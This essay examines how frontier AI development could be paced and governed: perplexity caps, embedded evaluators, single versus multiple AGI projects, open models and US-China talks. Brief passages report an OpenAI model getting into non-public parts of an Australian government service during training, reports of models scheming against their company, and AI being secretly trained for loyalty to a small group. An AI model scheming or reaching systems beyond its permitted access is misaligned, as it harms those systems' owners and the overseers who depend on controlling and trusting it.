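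In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much a cap could slow progress. He compared reasoning models with published weights on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities improved 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov concludes that, if the result applies to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Progress that now takes 12 months could then take up to about 23. His margin of error, 35% to 75%, puts that upper limit between 16 and 34 months.

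If Kaplan's third objection is right, the real effect would be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their money and best researchers to reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether his trend would continue after such a change. Even so, a delay of several months is roughly on the scale of the year or two Amodei talks about gaining.

Pachocki's proposal already answers part of this criticism, because he would combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan presents the drawbacks as problems that a full pacing system would have to mitigate, so the two positions are fairly close. A limit would be harder to evade if it also covered reinforcement learning, perhaps by capping the computing power spent on it or by using secret capability tests.

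A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't measure how capable AI is relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years but are still worse at many jobs, and no perplexity score marks the point where a model becomes twice as clever as a scientist. Developers could learn from experience which abilities tend to appear at which scores, but Mowshowitz quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted this for the models OpenAI had already built. Companies would have to choose each threshold before knowing which abilities a model would gain just past it.

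The education researcher Stephen Downes thought OpenAI's two principles were a fancy way of saying there were no limits. This is too harsh if developers really must show that their safeguards work before each threshold moves, but it would be accurate if the same companies set the thresholds, judged the safeguards and moved the thresholds whenever they were ready to pass them.

The choice between limiting speed and limiting capability also affects who wins. If all companies have to advance at the same limited rate, the leader stays in front, but if they all have to wait at the same capability threshold, the others can catch up. Anthropic, which Dave Karpf of George Washington University describes as currently winning the race, has proposed speed limits, and OpenAI has proposed thresholds. Both have serious safety arguments, but each has chosen the kind of limit that would suit its market position.

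### Checking a willing company

Outside evaluators can verify a good deal if the company gives them employee-like access. They could run secret test text through a model during training, read the training logs, ask researchers what they were working on, and check whether a planned safety study had happened. They could also find models that the company uses only internally.

Outside verification has already had a partial trial. METR received internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore mostly had to trust METR, which could check Anthropic's claims. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI strongly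 suspects that the redacted material includes perplexity figures, though he has no inside information.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and matching those salaries would probably require money from Anthropic's own backers. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

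Karpf cites another writer, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges is right about authority. But METR has been a little more independent than Karpf expected. In November it said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A law that required companies to admit evaluators, paid the evaluators with public money and protected them from dismissal by the company would address much of Karpf's criticism. In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and made this one of his five principles for legislation.

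### Checking competitors and rival states

Companies that agree to slow down need to know about their competitors' work without seeing their secrets. One team of evaluators, or several using the same methods, could inspect each company and tell the others only whether it was within the agreed limits. This could work reasonably well among companies that admit evaluators. Employees would provide a second check, because researchers often move between laboratories, and the July petition suggests that many care enough about the issue to report a secret training run. A developer that refused to take part would be much harder to assess, though cloud providers and chip suppliers would know roughly how much computing power it had.

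Verification between rival states is the least developed part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Brundage and others, found that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules on large AI projects. Some rely on security features inside the chips, some on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and some on people, such as whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a state would have to defeat every method in use. But many of the necessary devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against deliberate attack, so a government could not have installed them the month after signing a treaty.

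Verifying an agreement would be harder than Amodei's comparison with missile treaties suggests. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are doing. Pretraining is easier to detect than reinforcement learning because it usually needs thousands of closely connected chips working on one job for weeks. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, which looks more like ordinary use and is easier to spread over several sites. If a perplexity cap pushed developers towards reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, their work would therefore be harder for foreign inspectors to detect.

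The agreements on Amodei's list also differ in how easily outsiders could check them. Anyone can test whether a country's public models help with biological weapons, so governments could partly check the narrowest ban from outside, but they could not check secret military projects this way. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. To check a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, outsiders would need to know how a rival's researchers use AI inside their laboratories, which both companies and governments guard closely.

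*Plan A* would make inspection easier by having developers reveal everything except their weights, but competitors could then copy the leading developers' methods. *Plan A* can accept this because it aims to spread power among more companies and countries. Such copying would conflict with Amodei's aim of keeping democracies ahead and with his continued support for export controls.

### Free to slow down already

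The companies' critics can fairly ask why they need any of this before slowing down. ABC News notes that in theory the leading AI startups could slow down at any time. Basu reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said after the White House signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If they have, it is reasonable to expect them to act without waiting for Congress or China. Altman said much the same about OpenAI in September, and he has said that it paused its model training during the summer.

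A company that slowed down alone for a year would probably lose customers, staff and investors to less careful competitors, and might not make the world any safer. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't excuse a company from smaller steps, such as admitting evaluators, publishing its perplexity figures, or keeping a risky model out of internal use for a few more weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done or promised some of these things, which makes their calls for a wider slowdown more credible.

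Karpf's deeper objection is to letting Amodei set the terms. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. OpenAI did postpone its own, saying it wanted to be able to "make confident safety decisions". Karpf would rather the government regulate the industry without taking instructions from the companies. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has suggested that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding them liable for harm.

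He is right that companies should not have the final say over a limit that affects everyone. But a regulator would need some of the companies' knowledge to write a workable limit. Pachocki and Kaplan could argue about perplexity only because their companies had measurements that few outsiders had seen.

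## Who would build AGI: one project or several companies

Suppose an American company has the chips, staff and money to begin training a model next week, and expects that model to reach AGI. The table shows what would happen to that training run under each of the five main approaches. Entries marked "said" are things a leader has stated, and those marked "inferred" seem to follow from the rest of his plan. None of the leaders has presented the national-security partnership as a complete plan for AGI, so entries marked "practice" describe how American companies and agencies already work.

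| Approach | Who trains the model | Who authorises it | Who holds the model | Who shares the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project (Hassabis, 2025–26) | The joint project (said) | The project's own governing body (inferred); a UN-like body has a say in deployment (said) | The project (inferred) | Everyone, by unspecified means (said) |
| International inspectorate (Altman, 2023) | The company (said) | A national agency licenses training; an international authority inspects and can restrict deployment (said) | The company (inferred), under the authority's security rules (said) | The company and its investors (inferred) |
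| Coalition of democracies (Amodei, 2024–26) | A company in a member country (said) | Nobody before training (inferred); that country's regulator can block release (said) | The company (inferred) | The company and its investors (inferred); member countries get a share of the benefits (said) |
| National-security partnership (US, 2026) | The company (practice) | Nobody before training; officials may examine the model before release (practice) | The company, with copies on government systems (practice) | The company and its investors; the government gets military and intelligence uses (inferred) |
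| US testing body (Hassabis, July 2026) | The company (said) | Nobody before training (inferred); the body tests before release and could later keep a failed model off the US market (said) | The company (inferred) | The company and its investors (inferred) |

Only the joint project takes the training run away from the company. The other approaches let the company build and keep the model, and differ mainly in who can interfere and when. Of these, only the inspectorate would let anyone refuse permission to train, and that depends on the licences Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023 but had turned against by 2025. The limits on speed or capability that Amodei and Altman proposed in autumn 2026 might make the company wait or stop partway, but no law requires them yet. This gap is serious because a model close to AGI could do harm inside the laboratory before anyone outside had tested it.

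The last column is mostly inference. All three leaders say that AGI should benefit everyone, but they have said much less about who would receive the income from it. Unless governments change the rules, most of that income would go to shareholders.

The national-security partnership could also suddenly turn into a single project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act, the law that Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke against Anthropic. The act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services, so a government project could take enough of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would remain private, at least formally. Experts disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

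### A consortium that would bar everyone else

One argument for a single project needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose that each separate attempt at AGI has a 5% chance of producing something nobody can control, and that these chances are independent. One project then carries a 5% risk, but five carry a much larger one:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The real difference would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. A single project might also be more likely to fail than any one of the five companies, since fewer people could point out its errors. But it would have no competitor to beat, so it could spend more time on safety.

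*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design of this kind, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member states would sign a treaty banning everybody else from training runs above a certain size, and would require cloud-computing companies to block such runs. They would also control exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues think it is too late to audit a dangerous system after somebody has built it, so they want constant supervision during training and the power to stop it.

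They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. About 290 of the H100 chips in the earlier example could do that much training in 100 days. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at roughly 20 times the limit, so the leading companies would have had to stop building models of that class immediately. The limit would have to fall as training methods improved. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

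Inside the consortium, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose safety they could prove. They would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, and would stop if they failed. The first products would be scientific discoveries from narrow AI, which the consortium could share with every member at almost no cost. General-purpose systems would come later. The site would have no connection to the internet, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible location because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

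The consortium would end competition between companies at the start, which is much more drastic than Hassabis's plan to let them compete until the final steps. Nobody would have to judge the right moment for a merger, but companies would have to give up frontier AI long before AGI is in sight.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that several research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. They suggest that the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be harder to secure. They also cite Amodei's remark that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a million people. This is as much a problem for their sealed laboratory as for Hassabis's joint project.

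Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that the consortium is one possible way to halt unchecked development, but do not assess its political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then turning those bans into a treaty. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes the consortium, adds that it would bring AGI under democratic oversight, and that development would go ahead once world leaders and experts judged it safe. Neither proposal can guarantee that the leaders making that judgement would be democratic.

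### One Western project or several

Forethought, an Oxford research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered a narrower merger, limited to Western developers. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps by less than its supporters hope. Teams inside one project can still compete, and a government can regulate separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and to look for faults in one another's systems. There has been some sign of this since Forethought wrote. Altman, for example, matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators within a day. There is less sign that regulation will restrain the race, since Congress still hasn't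 passed a law on frontier models.

Pooling Western chips in one project might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A large government project might also become slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause when one was most useful.

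A single project would have both advantages and drawbacks for security. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a much more attractive target, and spies might start attacking it earlier. If there were several companies, the government could still protect them or require them to protect themselves. Forethought thinks that stealing the model weights would be harder under a single project, but that rivals would try harder to do it.

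Forethought's main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It wouldn't need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the public might get weaker AI, and get it later. It would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies would be. A small group inside it might train AI to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders could detect this. Legal checks could help, but a powerful enough project might ignore them.

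Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would have much more reason to accept a dangerous concentration of power in exchange for a slower, more careful developer.

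The paper also argues that the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is designed. A single project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then let companies adapt and sell models slightly less capable than its best. Alternatively, separate companies could keep building AI but need a central body's approval to train anything significantly more capable. The second design would fill the gap in the table, since the central body could stop a company's training run without taking over the company.

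### An "Intelsat for AGI"

A later Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more favourable to a joint project, provided that several governments oversee it. Its model is Intelsat, which a group of countries led by the United States set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. An earlier Forethought paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), argued that Intelsat is a better comparison than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for science or war.

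The United States and eight allies would found the project and agree to ban frontier training outside it. They would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. In the example, researchers at the company that is ready to train AGI might therefore still build the model, but as contractors.

Equity would determine both votes and profits. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. The remaining 10% would go to every country in good standing, including those that had merely agreed not to train frontier models. None of the other designs is as specific about who would share the gains.

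With 52% of the votes, the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models and when to deploy them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but every founder would have a switch that could shut them all down.

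These safeguards are clever but untested. A kill switch protects the other founders only if American officials can't disable it, and those officials would control the buildings. The split weights might worry the US government too, because six allies could in principle unlock the model without its consent.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a project of this kind is the best feasible way to govern the move from AGI to superintelligence. The apparent conflict with the 2024 paper arises because the two make different comparisons. The earlier paper was mostly about an American monopoly closely tied to the US government. The later one favors a monopoly so that its managers can slow down at the critical time, and relies on other countries to stop any one government from controlling it. This matters so much because, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to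 build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen one, if progress after AGI is fast enough.

The later paper still lists concentration of power and bad, bureaucratic decisions among the main reasons for doubt. Forethought describes the 2026 series as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications and doesn't currently plan to continue most of it.

### The price of a lead

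CERN's yearly budget is roughly $1.5 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about 60 times as much capital spending in 2025, about $91 billion, mostly on servers and data centres. In February 2026 it told investors to expect roughly twice as much spending that year. A joint project with CERN's budget could do useful safety research but could not train a frontier model.

Forethought extrapolates from current trends that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That is more than 600 years of CERN's budget. Under the Intelsat plan, the paying members would also have to cover the 10% of equity that the project gives away. For a $1 trillion run, the American share would be:

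52 ÷ 90 × $1 trillion ≈ $580 billion

The eight other founders would together pay about $170 billion. Forethought would like to start fairly soon, partly because governments may later find it politically impossible to spend this much.

Governments would also have to deal with the companies' owners. At the valuations investors were discussing in 2026, buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost over $3 trillion, not including Google. Paying the companies as contractors and letting their shareholders buy into the project would cost less. A company that was falling behind might accept that, but the leading company would have less reason to agree, since it could hope for most of the profits from AGI instead of a small share.

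A law, a frightening accident, or a threat by allies to withhold chipmaking machines might change this calculation. Forethought suggests such a threat as a way to get the United States itself to negotiate. Some evidence also suggests that a company will voluntarily give up a little of its lead. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. These are real sacrifices in a close race, but very small compared with handing the model to somebody else.

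OpenAI's unusual structure might make a larger sacrifice possible. A non-profit foundation controls the company, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that its directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. On paper, they could give up the lead for safety's sake even if investors objected. But according to OpenAI, the foundation funds its charitable work from its stake in the company, which gains value as the company succeeds. *OpenAI Report Card*, from critics of the restructuring, adds that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine are therefore responsible for the business as well as the mission.

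### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was closer to AGI, and to help it instead. OpenAI feared that the late stages of development might become a race without time for safety. It planned to work out the details of the promise case by case.

OpenAI's promise is the closest any of the three companies has come to a plan for merging with a competitor. It has an advantage over Hassabis's plan because one company could reduce the number of competitors by acting alone, without everyone's agreement. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was close to AGI and shared its values. The promise also doesn't cover what OpenAI should do if it is ahead.

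The promise probably no longer means much. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work and left the promise out. He wrote instead that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker commitment, because a company can collaborate for a few months and then resume competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

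OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the clause, however. The Charter was still on its website in August 2026, and Altman did not say that his new principles replace it, although he promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when and why its principles change. But in June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as its guide when it set out its public policy agenda. The company therefore seems to have stopped using the promise as a guide without formally withdrawing it.

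The circumstances the clause describes may already exist. Altman thinks superintelligence may be close, and by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic appeared to be ahead. Taken literally, the clause would require OpenAI to ask whether Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious enough to deserve its help. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits assumes instead that the companies will keep competing.

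Altman also has a principled reason for changing his mind. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was for nobody to have the ring. If OpenAI helped the leading project finish first, it would help that project gain this power. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI likewise argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a reasonable objection to the clause, though it also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

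### Spreading powerful AI widely

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta goes further and rejects the idea that AI is safe only if a few trusted groups control it. He published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 July 2026 and a longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in August. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people have different values, and that people would be safer if everyone had their own superintelligence and could check everyone else.

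He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, he expects justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about hacking, since defenders with powerful AI could find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would otherwise exploit.

A few days earlier, on 24 July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had made a related case for open models. According to Axios, he argued that they give American developers and cyberdefenders more tools, and got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. Meta also said that an independent board would approve its safety criteria for releases.

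But people can have access to a model without controlling it. 新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg does not propose to release everything openly, and that in 2025 he said Meta would be careful about which capabilities it released. If Meta trained the first AGI, it could keep the weights and let billions of people use the system on its terms. Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, would then hold the kind of power he warns about. The Decoder similarly notes that Altman's principles offer people access to AGI without calling for many competing providers.

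Equal access would not give everyone equal power either. Meta plans to offer a free service and to auction extra computing power to people who want more. A large company could therefore buy far more computing power for its superintelligent AI lawyer than its opponent could afford. The gap might still be smaller than today's gap between rich and poor litigants, which is a point in Zuckerberg's favour.

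Zuckerberg's argument works best for hacking, because the same AI can find a flaw and help to fix it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because somebody might release a virus in a day, while a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture even if AI designs it immediately. He admits there is little precedent for judging this risk. He wants companies to let the government examine models partway through training, which would give officials earlier warning than Hassabis's 30-day review. OpenAI takes a middle position. It says that no company or small group should control the economy, but also that no malicious individual should be able to harm thousands of people easily.

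Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control AI, citing reports that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months. According to Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to Zuckerberg by calling on governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and favour controllable tools. If developers can control AGI, spreading it widely could protect people from whoever built it first, but otherwise every additional copy would be another system that somebody has to contain.

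## Whether China would take part

China has advanced models, its own chip industry and a government that can order companies to speed up or stop. A plan for governing AGI therefore has to include China, restrain it or stay ahead of it. Each of the three leaders has leaned towards more than one of these approaches, and none has published a full account of what he would offer China.

### China's place in each plan

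China could be a partner in Hassabis's joint project, though this is inferred from his wish to involve the world's best minds and his view that a pause is no use unless the whole world agrees. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind American ones. If so, a project without Chinese members would have a close competitor from the start. His July plan for a US testing body explicitly includes Chinese companies, which would have to pass American tests to sell to American customers.

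The inspectorate Altman proposed in 2023 would include China as a member subject to inspection. This too is an inference, because the post described an authority over every project above a threshold and didn't name any country. Some of his other remarks support it. In June 2023 he told an AI conference in Beijing, by video, that making advanced AI safe would need the best minds from around the world, and that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute. A year later he was calling for a US-led coalition, though he still wanted a dialogue with China. In August 2025 he told CNBC that export controls alone probably wouldn't hold China back, since it could build its own chip factories or find other ways around them. He hasn't said whether Chinese inspectors could visit OpenAI's data centres in return.

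Amodei has been the most explicit about China's role. China would start outside the coalition he proposes and could join if it met the members' standards. These include giving up AI-powered repression, which would require the present Chinese government to change how it rules.

In practice, the national-security partnership treats China as an adversary, though no leader's blueprint does. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A laboratory can hold two of these positions at once. For example, OpenAI's chief executive has asked for an inspectorate that would presumably include China, while his company supplies the armed forces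 that plan to deter China.

### Amodei's talks and Amodei's export controls

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling American AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, had told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic had also stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies are based.

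In February, a few weeks after Davos, Amodei discussed in an interview with *The New York Times* a slowdown that the United States and China would enter together and could each verify. In his September essay on pacing he called China the "toughest dilemma". He had told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the two countries are level, Americans have to worry both that China's AI will be unsafe and that China will use it to dominate them, and that slowing down to reduce the first danger increases the second. An American lead eases the dilemma, and he thinks export controls are the safest way to get one.

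So the controls and the talks are meant to work together. The controls provide time for safety work whether or not China agrees to anything, and the talks might add more. There is precedent for doing both. From 1949 to 1994, Western governments jointly restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, and during that period the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their missiles.

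Amodei offers China little in exchange for slowing down, which is the weakness of his plan. To get chips, a country must join the coalition and meet political conditions that Beijing won't accept soon. If China slowed its AI development and changed nothing else, the chip controls would presumably remain. Beijing could still gain from such a deal, because it too would face less danger from a reckless race, but it would have to value that safety highly.

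### What Beijing asks for

China's official position has been fairly consistent since October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Beijing would see Amodei's coalition in roughly these terms. The initiative also calls for AI to stay under human control and supports discussing an international governing institution within the United Nations.

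In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed such an institution, a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely home. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. As Chinese officials have described it, the organisation would help countries share technology, train people and align their rules. China's accompanying action plan mentions risk assessment and common testing, but the organisation would have no right to enter laboratories and inspect them. It would most resemble the UN-like body in Hassabis's 2025 proposal. Poorer countries have good reasons to like it, but it would do little to stop a dangerous training run in China or anywhere else.

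Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave a more revealing statement in September 2026, in a briefing on Xi's visit to Washington. The two presidents had agreed to base relations on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Wang said that respect included respecting each country's choice of social system and that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He also said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. Under Wang's definitions, Amodei's conditions for membership would violate the principle of respect, and a 24-month American lead would violate the principle of fairness.

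Unofficial Chinese reactions are harder to summarise, but Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports a telling one at second hand. An American columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Americans often cite Cold War arms control as an encouraging example, but someone in Beijing may see it as something a superpower signed on its way to collapse. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union dissolved, probably reinforces that impression.

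Several of China's most senior AI scholars have nevertheless endorsed strict limits. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and others met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which is close to the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants. The scholars don't speak for the government, though some of them advise it, and their signatures suggest that a Chinese delegation would at least understand what the Americans were proposing.

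China has also accepted intrusive inspection when the rules applied to everyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times, and they also inspect American sites. The convention is a better precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts both countries from most inspections. But chemical plants are much less sensitive than an AI laboratory, and neither government expects its future power to depend on chemical weapons.

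### The Washington agreement and what followed

The first concrete arrangement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Chinese and US delegations had discussed AI the weekend before, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent had focused on creating a channel for emergencies.

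Both governments published the result, and their texts nearly match. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists, as the seventh of eight items, a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The White House published its version in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages side by side. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised by November and China promised in November. The White House also reported that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

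Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. An incident in June 2026 shows why such a channel might be useful. During an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American servers and might well have taken it for an attack. Over a hotline, they could have been told quickly that nobody had ordered it, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe the caller.

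The governments have settled very few of the details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November no public document specified who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary mentioned neither. A channel also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

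CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That seems about right. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, and the first treaty limiting US and Soviet missiles followed nine years later. A similar delay would be too long for AI developers who expect AGI within two or three years.

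Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and Trump listed "super intelligence" among areas for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump, rather than Xi, objected to global rules, warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

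The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. This goes further than Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes as covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention military decisions, and neither side has proposed a way to check compliance. That would be difficult, because an inspector who found a human in a command post couldn't easily tell whether that person was making the decisions.

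Meanwhile the United States tightened its export controls. The Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips through data centres in other countries, which took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was also negotiating the dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained. By November, the Trump administration was therefore combining talks with controls, the approach Amodei favours.

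The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### When trust and verification are enough

People who disagree about a deal with China often disagree about what each country wants most. A simple table can show why this matters. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means the country likes that result better.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
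| United States slows down | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| United States races | US 3, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Here each country likes a shared slowdown (4) better than winning alone (3). If the United States expects China to slow down, it does best by slowing down too. If it expects China to race, it races, since 1 is better than 0. So the problem is trust. Call the probability that China keeps its word *p*. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice when:

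4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/2

Verification lowers the value of *p* at which the United States should slow down. Suppose inspectors would notice Chinese cheating soon enough for the United States to start racing again and get a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0. The United States should then slow down if *p* is above 1/6, so it no longer needs to think China is probably honest.

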